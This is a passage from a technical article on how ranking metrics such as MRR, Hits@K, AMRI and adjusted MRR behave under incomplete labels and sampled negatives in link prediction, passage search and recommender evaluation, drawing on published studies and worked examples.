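With log-MRR and p-MRR, the curves came closer to the straight line on which reported and true scores are equal, and the models' curves lay closer together. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a result under MRR against these metrics. Their evidence is a set of plots, and they do not count how many pairs of models each metric puts in the wrong order. Closeness to the line is also a weak criterion on its own. As p approaches 0, p-MRR gives every model a score near 1 on both tests, which puts them all on the line without showing which is better.

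The experiment leaves out queries with few answers, where the effect is smallest, and this favors the theory. It also goes beyond the theory, which assumes that a model sorts answers into two groups and shuffles each. Trained models score some answers higher than others, and they rank some false candidates near the top. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out queries with few answers, and that family relations follow strict rules, unlike much of what Freebase contains.

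### Does a smaller exponent make the score more reliable?

Moon and colleagues extend the analysis to PROBE, their stretched version of 1/r^α. They prove that the slope of the expected score against true strength shrinks as α grows, so a small α should make differences in strength easier to see.

The lemma starts from a formula that leaves out the answers a model fails to identify. This is harmless for MRR, because those answers score almost 0, but at α = −1, where PROBE equals AUC, they score 0.5 on average. Including them in the example with 43 answers, at strength 0.7, gives slopes of 0.09 at α = 1, 0.64 at α = 0 and 0.50 at α = −1, so the slope does not keep rising as α falls. The idea behind the lemma still holds in another form, because missing answers reduce the slope from 0.90 to 0.64 at α = 0 but barely change it at α = −1, where it would be 0.50 with complete data too.

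Moon and colleagues used the same family-tree graph with 75% of the facts kept, and trained five versions each of RotatE and ComplEx. They report that the order of the models changed substantially between the complete and incomplete tests under Hits@K and p-MRR, but hardly at all under PROBE.

This does not test the lemma, which concerns changes in α. The description of the experiment gives no value of α for PROBE, and the results appear in a figure without correlations. The comparison with p-MRR is also puzzling, because stretching the scores cannot change which model wins if all queries have the same weight and about the same number of candidates. PROBE must then order models almost exactly as p-MRR does with the same exponent. Any real advantage must come from an exponent outside the 0.25 to 1 range tested for p-MRR or from PROBE's extra weight on rare cases, and the experiment doesn't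 separate the two.

The two papers also differ somewhat on p-MRR, which reduces the problem in one but still reorders models in the other. Both results can be true, since a metric can improve on MRR and still put many pairs of closely matched models in the wrong order.

### Filling the gaps by hand

Real graphs have no complete version to compare with, but people can check the predictions that matter most. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective*, sampled 1,023 test facts from FB15k-237 and collected the top ten candidates from each of six models for every question. After automatically discarding obviously false combinations, they had five graduate students check the remaining 12,599 against Wikipedia and other sources. Two students judged each candidate, and a third settled disagreements. The students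 found 1,715 correct facts that the sample did not list, more than the 1,023 it did.

Zhou and colleagues ranked 13 models on the original sample and again with the new facts added. Kendall's τ between the two orders was:

| Metric | τ |
|---|---|
| Hits@10 | 0.26 |
| Mean rank | 0.23 |
| Hits@1 | −0.05 |
| MRR | −0.23 |
| Hits@3 | −0.44 |

Under MRR, 48 of the 78 pairs of models changed order. The model ranked first on the full original test set fell to eighth, and the one ranked twelfth rose to fourth. The small sample size explains little of this, because the MRR order on the original sample differed from the order on the full test set for only eight pairs.

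The two metrics that react least at the very top did best, as the theory predicts. But if two orderings of 13 models are unrelated, τ is typically about 0.2 away from zero by chance. The values for MRR and mean rank are both roughly that far from zero, so neither metric's original order was much help in predicting its new one. It is much less certain that mean rank was more reliable than MRR.

Displaced ranks explain only part of the change in the models' order. For one-to-one relations, the order did not change, which fits the theory. But questions that ask for the head of a one-to-many relation also have only one correct answer, so no unlisted answer can have displaced it, and τ under MRR was still just 0.03. The set of questions had changed, because each new fact adds its own questions to the average. The six models that supplied the candidates were also among the 13, and they may have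 gained because the new facts came from their own top tens.

As one remedy, Zhou and colleagues kept MRR but counted each question once, using the rank of its best listed answer. This raised τ by 0.41, to about 0.18. On the full FB15k-237 test set, the order of the models also changed less when the researchers removed a random fifth of the facts, with τ above 0.95 instead of about 0.8. They suggest reporting this average alongside the usual one, because counting each question once can give too much weight to one-to-one relations.

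Another approach, used in the link prediction paper *BLADE* (2026), is to remove some true facts before training and then measure how well the model finds them among false candidates for the same relation. The paper reports AUPRC and precision over the number of top predictions a reviewer could check, separately from filtered MRR. This avoids the problem only to the extent that the candidates treated as false really are false.

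### One labelled passage per query

Search has a similar problem in MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with queries from the search engine Bing. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) report in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* that an assessor saw ten passages for each query and marked one that contained an answer, or occasionally several. The assessors were not asked to find every answer or the best one. Of the 6,980 development queries, 94% have a single labelled passage. Systems are compared by MRR over the first ten results.

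For the query "how long is super bowl game", BM25 returned three passages that all say the event lasts about four hours. Only the third is labeled as relevant, so the reciprocal rank is 0.33.

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested how often this matters using a neural search system that ranked 30th on the public leaderboard at the time. On 5,112 queries, its top passage differed from the labelled one, and crowd workers who saw the two side by side preferred the system's passage 58.6% of the time. A system that always put the labelled passage first would have a perfect MRR, but on those queries people would more often prefer the 30th-place system's top result.

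The workers were not very consistent. When the system had ranked the labelled passage first, they preferred it to the system's second choice only 65.7% of the time. But random errors pull such percentages towards 50%, so such errors are unlikely to explain the workers' preference for the system's passages.

Arabzadeh and colleagues then collected the top passages that leading systems returned for 500 queries, had workers compare them in pairs, and used each query's winning passage as its new label. A system that always returned the old label first would have an MRR of only 0.332 under the new labels. The τ between the old and new rankings of 16 systems was 0.65, which means that 21 of the 120 pairs of systems switched order. Nineteen of those 21 were among the 45 pairs formed by the old top ten, and the system that had ranked first fell to seventh.

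This is the pattern to expect if missing answers hurt good systems most. As systems improve, they find more passages that are better than the labelled one, and each of these pushes it down the ranking. The way the new labels were collected may also explain part of the change, because they came from the leading systems' own results, and not every system in the comparison contributed.

Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat (2021), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection*, found, however, that counting more passages as relevant raised scores markedly but left the order of systems fairly stable. They used the labelled passage as a search query, treated up to 20 of the most similar passages as relevant too, and scored 75 systems again. A version of τ that gives more weight to the best systems stayed above 0.9 for all three metrics they tried.

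The two studies add different kinds of answers. Passages that resemble the labelled one are likely to favor the same systems it does. The crowd workers could also choose a passage that answers a different meaning of the query. For "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about climbing the career ladder, but the workers preferred one about an instruction used to program industrial controllers. A search for passages similar to the first would probably miss the second. Mackenzie and colleagues checked their method on only 20 queries, and judged 14 of the 20 passages in tenth place to be at least as good as the labelled one.

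The sparse labels are still useful for training. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) notes that systems trained on them seem to benefit even when tested on NIST's much fuller judgments. But the sparse labels may be too few to show which of two excellent systems is better.

### When judging stops near the top

There is a reasonable argument for preferring top-heavy metrics when judgments are incomplete. It comes from search evaluations that use pooling, where assessors judge the first d documents from every participating system and all other documents count as irrelevant. Missing answers are then mostly far down the lists, where a top-heavy metric gives them little weight.

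Further judging can't change a participating system's reciprocal rank if the first relevant document is within the judged depth. RBP has 99% of its weight in the first 20 places with p = 0.8, but only 64% with p = 0.95. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, calculated how far unjudged documents could raise RBP scores on ClueWeb10, a web search test with judgments to depth 20. The average score could be anywhere from 0.332 to 0.337 with p = 0.8, and from 0.266 to 0.455 with p = 0.95.

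Average precision and nDCG are also vulnerable because they depend on the total number of relevant documents. If assessors find ten relevant documents and miss another ten, average precision is wrong even for a list in which they judged every relevant document. Lu and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the unjudged documents in the systems' top 50 on the ClueWeb collections could be relevant, which would double the number of known relevant documents.

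They also tested what happens to a system that took no part in the pooling. They removed the judgments that only one system, or one group of related systems, had contributed, and scored it again. The average changes on ClueWeb10, with 21 systems, were:

| Metric | One system left out: score | Places moved | Related group left out: score | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | −17.5% | 2.4 | −42.7% | 5.4 |
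| RBP, p = 0.95 | −15.3% | 2.2 | −37.4% | 5.9 |
| nDCG | −14.0% | 2.1 | −35.0% | 5.2 |
| RBP, p = 0.8 | −12.8% | 1.6 | −30.9% | 4.4 |

Scores on the most top-heavy of the four metrics fell least in every column, but a new kind of system would still lose almost a third of its score, because its unjudged documents can be anywhere in the list, including first place. The size of the loss depends heavily on how thoroughly the pool covers the relevant documents. On an older collection of news articles, leaving one system out of the pool changed scores by only about 1%.

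Another of their tests is less convincing. Using judgments to depth 10, they compared conclusions drawn at that depth with conclusions drawn from the first 1,000 places. The comparison confirmed 98% of the significant differences between systems found with RBP (p = 0.8) and 78% of those found with average precision. But RBP with p = 0.8 puts only 11% of its weight below rank 10, so its conclusions could hardly have changed, whether or not they were right.

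Both sides are right about their own data. Pooling concentrates the judgments at the top of the rankings, so the correct answers it misses are mostly further down, and a top-heavy metric is the safer choice. The facts in a knowledge graph and the labels in MS MARCO existed before anyone ran the models under test. Nobody has checked what those models rank first, so a top-heavy metric is the riskier choice for these datasets.

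People can bring link prediction closer to the first case by judging the top predictions of every model in the comparison. A top-heavy metric requires fewer judgments. If each question is scored once, by the rank of its first correct answer, an assessor can stop at the first correct prediction. For the Olympics query, confirming that water polo was played in 1956 is enough to raise BetaE's reciprocal rank from 0.2 to 1. Correcting the mean rank of all the answers would require finding every answer.

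## How the number of candidates changes the weight on the top

Dropping the correct item from first place to second halves its reciprocal rank, but only if the evaluator ranks it against every candidate. Scoring millions of items for every query takes time, so many researchers rank the correct item against a small random sample of wrong answers, called negatives. The recommender studies that Rendle cites used between 50 and 200 negatives from catalogues of 2,000 to 2 million items. The sampled metrics keep their usual names, such as nDCG or Hits@10, but their values change quite differently with rank.

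### What a sample does to reciprocal rank

Suppose the correct item has rank r among n candidates. Of the n − 1 others, r − 1 are ahead of it, so a random negative is ahead with probability p = (r − 1)/(n − 1). If the evaluator draws m negatives with replacement, the number that are ahead follows a binomial distribution, and the item's rank in the sample is that number plus 1. Its expected reciprocal rank is

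Σ C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k) / (k + 1), summed over k from 0 to m.

Because C(m, k)/(k + 1) equals C(m + 1, k + 1)/(m + 1), this is 1/((m + 1)p) times the probability of at least one success in m + 1 draws:

(1 − (1 − p)^(m + 1)) / ((m + 1)p).

Rendle gives this formula for r > 1. (A second form of it in the paper has n + 1 in place of n − 1.) An item at rank 1 always scores 1. For 14,541 candidates, about as many as in FB15k-237, the expected scores are:

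| True rank | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 14,541 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00007 |
| 1,000 negatives | 1 | 0.966 | 0.746 | 0.147 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 50 negatives | 1 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.847 | 0.278 | 0.020 |

With 50 sampled negatives, a drop from rank 1 to rank 2 in the full ranking lowers expected reciprocal rank by 0.002, and a drop from rank 100 to rank 1,000 lowers it by 0.57. Without sampling, the same drops lower reciprocal rank by 0.5 and 0.009. With sampling, the drop from 1 to 2 lowers the score only 1.25 times as much as the drop from 100 to 101, compared with about 5,000 times as much without it.

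The sampled score starts to fall like a reciprocal around rank n/m, here about 290, where one sampled negative is ahead of the correct item on average. Near the top, the score falls almost in a straight line, by about m/(2n) per place. Far beyond rank n/m, it is roughly n/m times 1/r. An item loses half its score by slipping from rank 1 to rank 2 in a full ranking, but it has to slip to about rank 460 to lose half its sampled score.

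The effect can be extreme on large graphs. Hoyt and colleagues mention a competition that ranks 1,001 candidates from a graph of about 80 million entities. If the other 1,000 candidates were a uniform random sample, an entity ranked 10,000th in the full graph would have an average reciprocal rank of about 0.94.

Sampling also makes the cut-off in Hits@K less sharp. If an evaluation samples 50 negatives from 14,541 candidates, an entity at true rank 1,000 counts as a top-ten hit 99.8% of the time, and one at rank 3,000 about 40% of the time.

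Rendle also works out the case of a single negative, the smallest possible sample. The correct item then ranks second with probability p and first otherwise, so a metric with rank score function f has the expected value (1 − p)f(1) + p·f(2). This is linear in the true rank for any f. In expectation, MRR and nDCG therefore order models exactly as AUC does, even though AUC doesn't emphasize the top, and Hits@K with K above 1 gives every model a perfect score. AUC has the same expected value for any sample size.

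### Recommenders that change places

A changed profile would do little harm if it kept the order of the models. Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, show that it does not. In their example, three recommenders rank 10,000 items for five users, each with one relevant item:

| | Ranks of the relevant items | MRR, all items | MRR, 99 negatives | Hits@10, all items | Hits@10, 99 negatives |
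|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.2 | 0.57 |

C has ten times the MRR of the others in the full ranking but the lowest MRR in the sample. Sampling raises the reciprocal rank of C's one good result, at rank 2, by about 0.5, and that of each of A's five results at rank 100 by about 0.6. The order also depends on the sample size. From highest MRR to lowest, it is A, C, B with fewer than 50 negatives; A, B, C with about 200; and C, A, B with about 500.

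These are expected scores, so repeating the test with new samples reproduces the same wrong order. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* describes sampled metrics as having high bias and low variance, a misleading combination because the results look stable.

Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with real recommenders on MovieLens, a set of film ratings by 6,040 users. Of the three methods they compared, Z was the best within the first ten places but ranked the relevant film near the very end for over 1,600 users. X rarely ranked it very low but was the weakest at the top. When the evaluation ranked all films, Z came first and X came last on Hits@10, nDCG@10 and average precision. With 100 negatives, X came first on all three metrics.

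Other experiments found that sampling changes the order of models. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* cites a study by Dallmann and colleagues in which neither uniform sampling nor sampling by popularity consistently reproduced the order from full rankings. According to *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), larger samples give an order closer to that of full rankings, but researchers should generally not sample on small datasets.

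### What a correction can recover

The simplest correction that Krichene and Rendle propose scales up the sampled rank before applying the metric. If the correct item has rank s in the sample, its estimated true rank is 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m. With m = 50 negatives sampled from n = 14,541 candidates, sampled rank 1 stays at 1 and sampled rank 2 becomes about 292. The corrected reciprocal rank is therefore either 1 or practically 0. On MovieLens, this correction made Hits@10 and nDCG@10 identical, because it scaled any sampled rank worse than 1 to a rank outside the first ten.

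A more elaborate correction assigns each possible sampled rank a score so that the expected result is as close as possible to the exact metric, with a penalty for variance. With a small penalty, it needed fewer than 60 negatives to correctly order X and Y, the third recommender, while the uncorrected metrics needed more than 1,000, about a third of the catalogue. In 100 repeated tests, this correction picked the better of two recommenders over 90% of the time, except when comparing Y and Z on average precision.

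Corrections make comparisons more reliable on average, but they can't recover information the sample doesn't contain. If the correct entity is at rank 2 among 14,541, the entity ahead of it appears in a sample of 50 only about 0.3% of the time. In all other samples, the correct entity comes first, just as it would if its full rank were 1. Even an entity at rank 100 comes first in about 71% of samples. No choice of scores can make such a test reliably distinguish first from second place on a single query.

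Later work addresses this limit. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proposes a new estimator and describes a "blind spot" in basic sampling, where estimates of top-K metrics can still have substantial errors when K is small. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), a dissertation, proposes adaptive sampling as a remedy. Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling where possible, and otherwise correcting the metric and repeating the test with different samples.

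*Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) takes the first approach for graphs whose links appear over time. It keeps existing models but ranks every possible destination of a link, so researchers no longer choose how many negatives to draw or from which distribution.

Ranking all candidates does not correct for incomplete labels, however. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compares the order of models on sparse data with their order on much denser data, and finds that the choice of candidates has the most visible effect on how well the two orders agree. On the video dataset KuaiRec, the best-agreeing design for one of the targets used all candidates, but its τ with the dense order was still −0.17.

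### Fifty negatives in 2026

Sampling is still common in inductive link prediction, where a model answers queries about entities it did not see in training. *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (2023) traces the use of 50 random negatives to a 2020 paper by Teru and colleagues, and notes that more recent papers rank all entities. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) still called random sampling the de facto standard for this task and found its results misleading. Its example is a question about someone's spouse, with 50 random entities drawn from a graph such as Freebase. If few of them are people who might be married to someone, a model can do well just by recognizing which entities are people.

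In *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues (2026) also rank the correct entity against 50 random negatives, to save computation. They repeat the test with five samples, which reduces the noise but not the bias. Their model, MGIL, reaches a Hits@10 of 98.8% on one version of the NELL-995 graph, but a model that always placed a tenth of all entities ahead of the correct one would score about 97.5% in the same test.

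The comparisons with other models are harder to defend. Khani and colleagues copy the competitors' scores from earlier papers. They acknowledge that the number of negatives may vary, but consider the comparison meaningful because all the papers report Hits@10. On the CoDEx-M graph, they list 70.1% for MGIL, 43.6% for NBFNet and 6.8% for NodePiece. A random order of 51 candidates would score 19.6%, far above NodePiece's score, so the copied figures almost certainly come from rankings with many more candidates. A random order of all 8,003 entities in the test graph would score only 0.1%. MGIL's lead may therefore come from ranking fewer candidates.

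On one of the WN18RR test graphs, MGIL has an MRR of 20.3%, against 17.6% for NBFNet, and a Hits@10 of 75.9%. Each top-10 hit adds at least 0.1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, so MGIL can have ranked the correct entity first in at most about 14% of samples. In the other samples, at least one of 50 random negatives ranked above the correct entity, which usually means that dozens of the graph's 2,975 entities would too. If NBFNet's score comes from a full ranking, MGIL would probably score lower than NBFNet in the same test.

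Saving time is a weak reason to sample candidates from graphs of this size. Cornell, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) found in *Are We Wasting Time?* that a full evaluation took about four seconds on a version of CoDEx-M with 17,050 entities.

### Choosing harder negatives

Full evaluation does become slow on much larger graphs. Cornell and colleagues needed about 26 minutes for ogbl-wikikg2, which has 2.5 million entities, and researchers repeat this check throughout training. To save time, Cornell and colleagues sample only from plausible candidates. A simple program counts which relations tend to share entities. For example, entities that have a parent often also have a place of residence. The program uses these counts to estimate how plausible each entity is as the head or tail of each relation. On FB15k-237, it gave a score of zero to 58% of all combinations, about 4 million, and only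 four of these occurred in the data, one of them in a false statement that the month of August is male.

Cornell and colleagues then tried weighted sampling, which draws entities in proportion to their plausibility, and set sampling, which draws evenly from the entities above a plausibility threshold. The table shows the average error in MRR for the ComplEx model, and how well each method reproduced the order of several models during training. The samples contained 10% of the entities, or about 8% for ogbl-wikikg2.

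| | Random | Weighted | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR error, FB15k-237 | 0.226 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| MRR error, CoDEx-L | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| MRR error, YAGO3-10 | 0.187 | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| MRR error, ogbl-wikikg2 | 0.094 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Kendall's τ, FB15k-237 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Kendall's τ, CoDEx-L | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.72 means 14% of model pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.91 means about 5%. On ogbl-wikikg2, a weighted sample of 2% of the entities estimated MRR accurately in about 20 seconds.

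The ratio n/m helps explain the errors of random sampling. When the sample contains a tenth of the entities, n/m is 10, and an entity at rank 10 scores about 0.66 instead of 0.1. Set sampling replaces n with the number of plausible entities. On FB15k-237, the threshold removed 93% of entities on average, so for many relations a sample of 10% of the graph would include every plausible candidate. In those cases, set sampling ranks all the plausible entities and no others, which explains why its errors are so small there.

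The method depends on relations that accept only certain types of entity. Cornell and colleagues exclude graphs such as WordNet, whose entities are all of one type, so the method does not apply to WN18RR. It also gave inaccurate scores for the TransE model on CoDEx-L, where even set sampling had an average error of 0.049.

Random samples are still useful within a single training run, because a biased score can show when a model has stopped improving even if it can't show which of two models is better. On FB15k-237, the sampled MRR tracked the true MRR during training, with correlations of at least 0.99 for all six models tested. But for ComplEx on CoDEx-L, the correlation was only 0.39.

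For ordinary networks with one type of link, Li and colleagues propose a similar remedy in their comparison of graph neural networks. They found that random false pairs in three large networks almost never have a common neighbor, so counting common neighbors is enough to reject them. Their method, HeaRT, creates separate false pairs for each true link by keeping one node and replacing the other. It selects the pairs that several heuristics rate as most likely to be real links. This is closer to how people use such models, for example to find new friends for a particular person.

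Harder negatives have two drawbacks. First, they put methods that resemble the heuristics used to choose them at a disadvantage, because those methods are the most likely to rank these negatives too high. Second, a candidate that looks correct is more likely to be a correct answer missing from the data. A random sample of 50 would rarely include any particular missing answer, but a sample of plausible candidates may include many. Choosing harder negatives therefore restores some of the focus on the top, but also brings back the errors that missing answers cause there.

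### Full rankings of different lengths

Even without sampling, the number of candidates affects what a score means. An entity in tenth place has a reciprocal rank of 0.1 whether there are 100 candidates or 100,000. With 100 candidates, 9% of the others are ahead of it. If the same share were ahead of it with 100,000 candidates, its rank would be about 9,100.

This can mislead researchers even on a single dataset. In entity alignment, a model matches entities in one knowledge graph with their counterparts in another, and the candidates are usually only the entities in the test set. Berrendorf and colleagues tested the same trained model on test sets of different sizes and found that smaller ones gave better scores. Some earlier studies had moved data from the test set to the training set and attributed the better scores to the extra training data, but part of the improvement came from the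 shorter list of candidates.

Their adjusted mean rank index (AMRI) compares the mean rank with the result expected from a random order, which is (N + 1)/2 for N candidates:

AMRI = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (expected mean rank − 1).

The last simplified form of AMRI in the paper leaves out the "1 −". A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores 0 on average, and the worst possible model scores −1. A mean rank of 10 gives an AMRI of 0.05 with 20 candidates and 0.99998 with a million. In the alignment experiment, AMRI hardly changed with the size of the test set but rose with more training data, so the model benefited from the extra data. If every query has the same number of candidates, AMRI equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it gives the top positions no extra weight.

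Hoyt and colleagues apply the same idea to MRR. Their adjusted MRR is (MRR − E)/(1 − E), where E is the MRR expected from a random order. For N candidates, E is exactly (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N. The paper uses ln N/(N − 1), which is close for large graphs but gives 0.203 instead of 0.232 for Nations, a graph of 14 entities. For an entity in tenth place, the adjustments have these effects:

| | 100 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
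|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected from a random order | 0.052 | 0.00012 |
| Adjusted reciprocal rank | 0.051 | 0.0999 |
| AMRI | 0.82 | 0.9998 |

The adjustment can change which dataset a model appears to do better on. In tests by Hoyt and colleagues, TuckER had a higher MRR on Nations than on WN18RR, which has about 40,000 entities, but a higher adjusted MRR on WN18RR. Random guessing would achieve much of TuckER's unadjusted score on Nations.

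On larger graphs, however, the adjustment barely changes the scores, because E is only 0.0007 for FB15k-237 and 0.0003 for WN18RR. The adjustment removes the credit for lucky guesses, which matters on a graph of 14 entities, but it does not account for how much harder it is to reach tenth place among 40,000 candidates than among 14,500.

Hoyt and colleagues also propose a z-score, which divides the difference between MRR and E by the standard deviation of MRR under random ordering. (The variance formula in the paper's appendix is misprinted and gives negative values.) For 1,000 queries and an MRR of 0.5, the z-score is about 35 on Nations and 2,500 on WN18RR. The z-score measures the strength of the evidence that a model beats random guessing, which is rarely in doubt for a trained model. It also depends on the size of the test set, since four times as many queries would double it at the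 same MRR. A larger z-score on one dataset therefore does not mean the model ranks entities better there.

All of these adjustments subtract one constant and divide by another, and both constants depend only on the dataset, so on any one dataset the adjustments don't change the order of the models or the focus on the top. Anyone can apply them to published results, and Hoyt and colleagues provide the constants for common benchmarks. A sampled MRR can't be converted to a full one in this way, because two models with the same sampled score can have very different scores in the full ranking.
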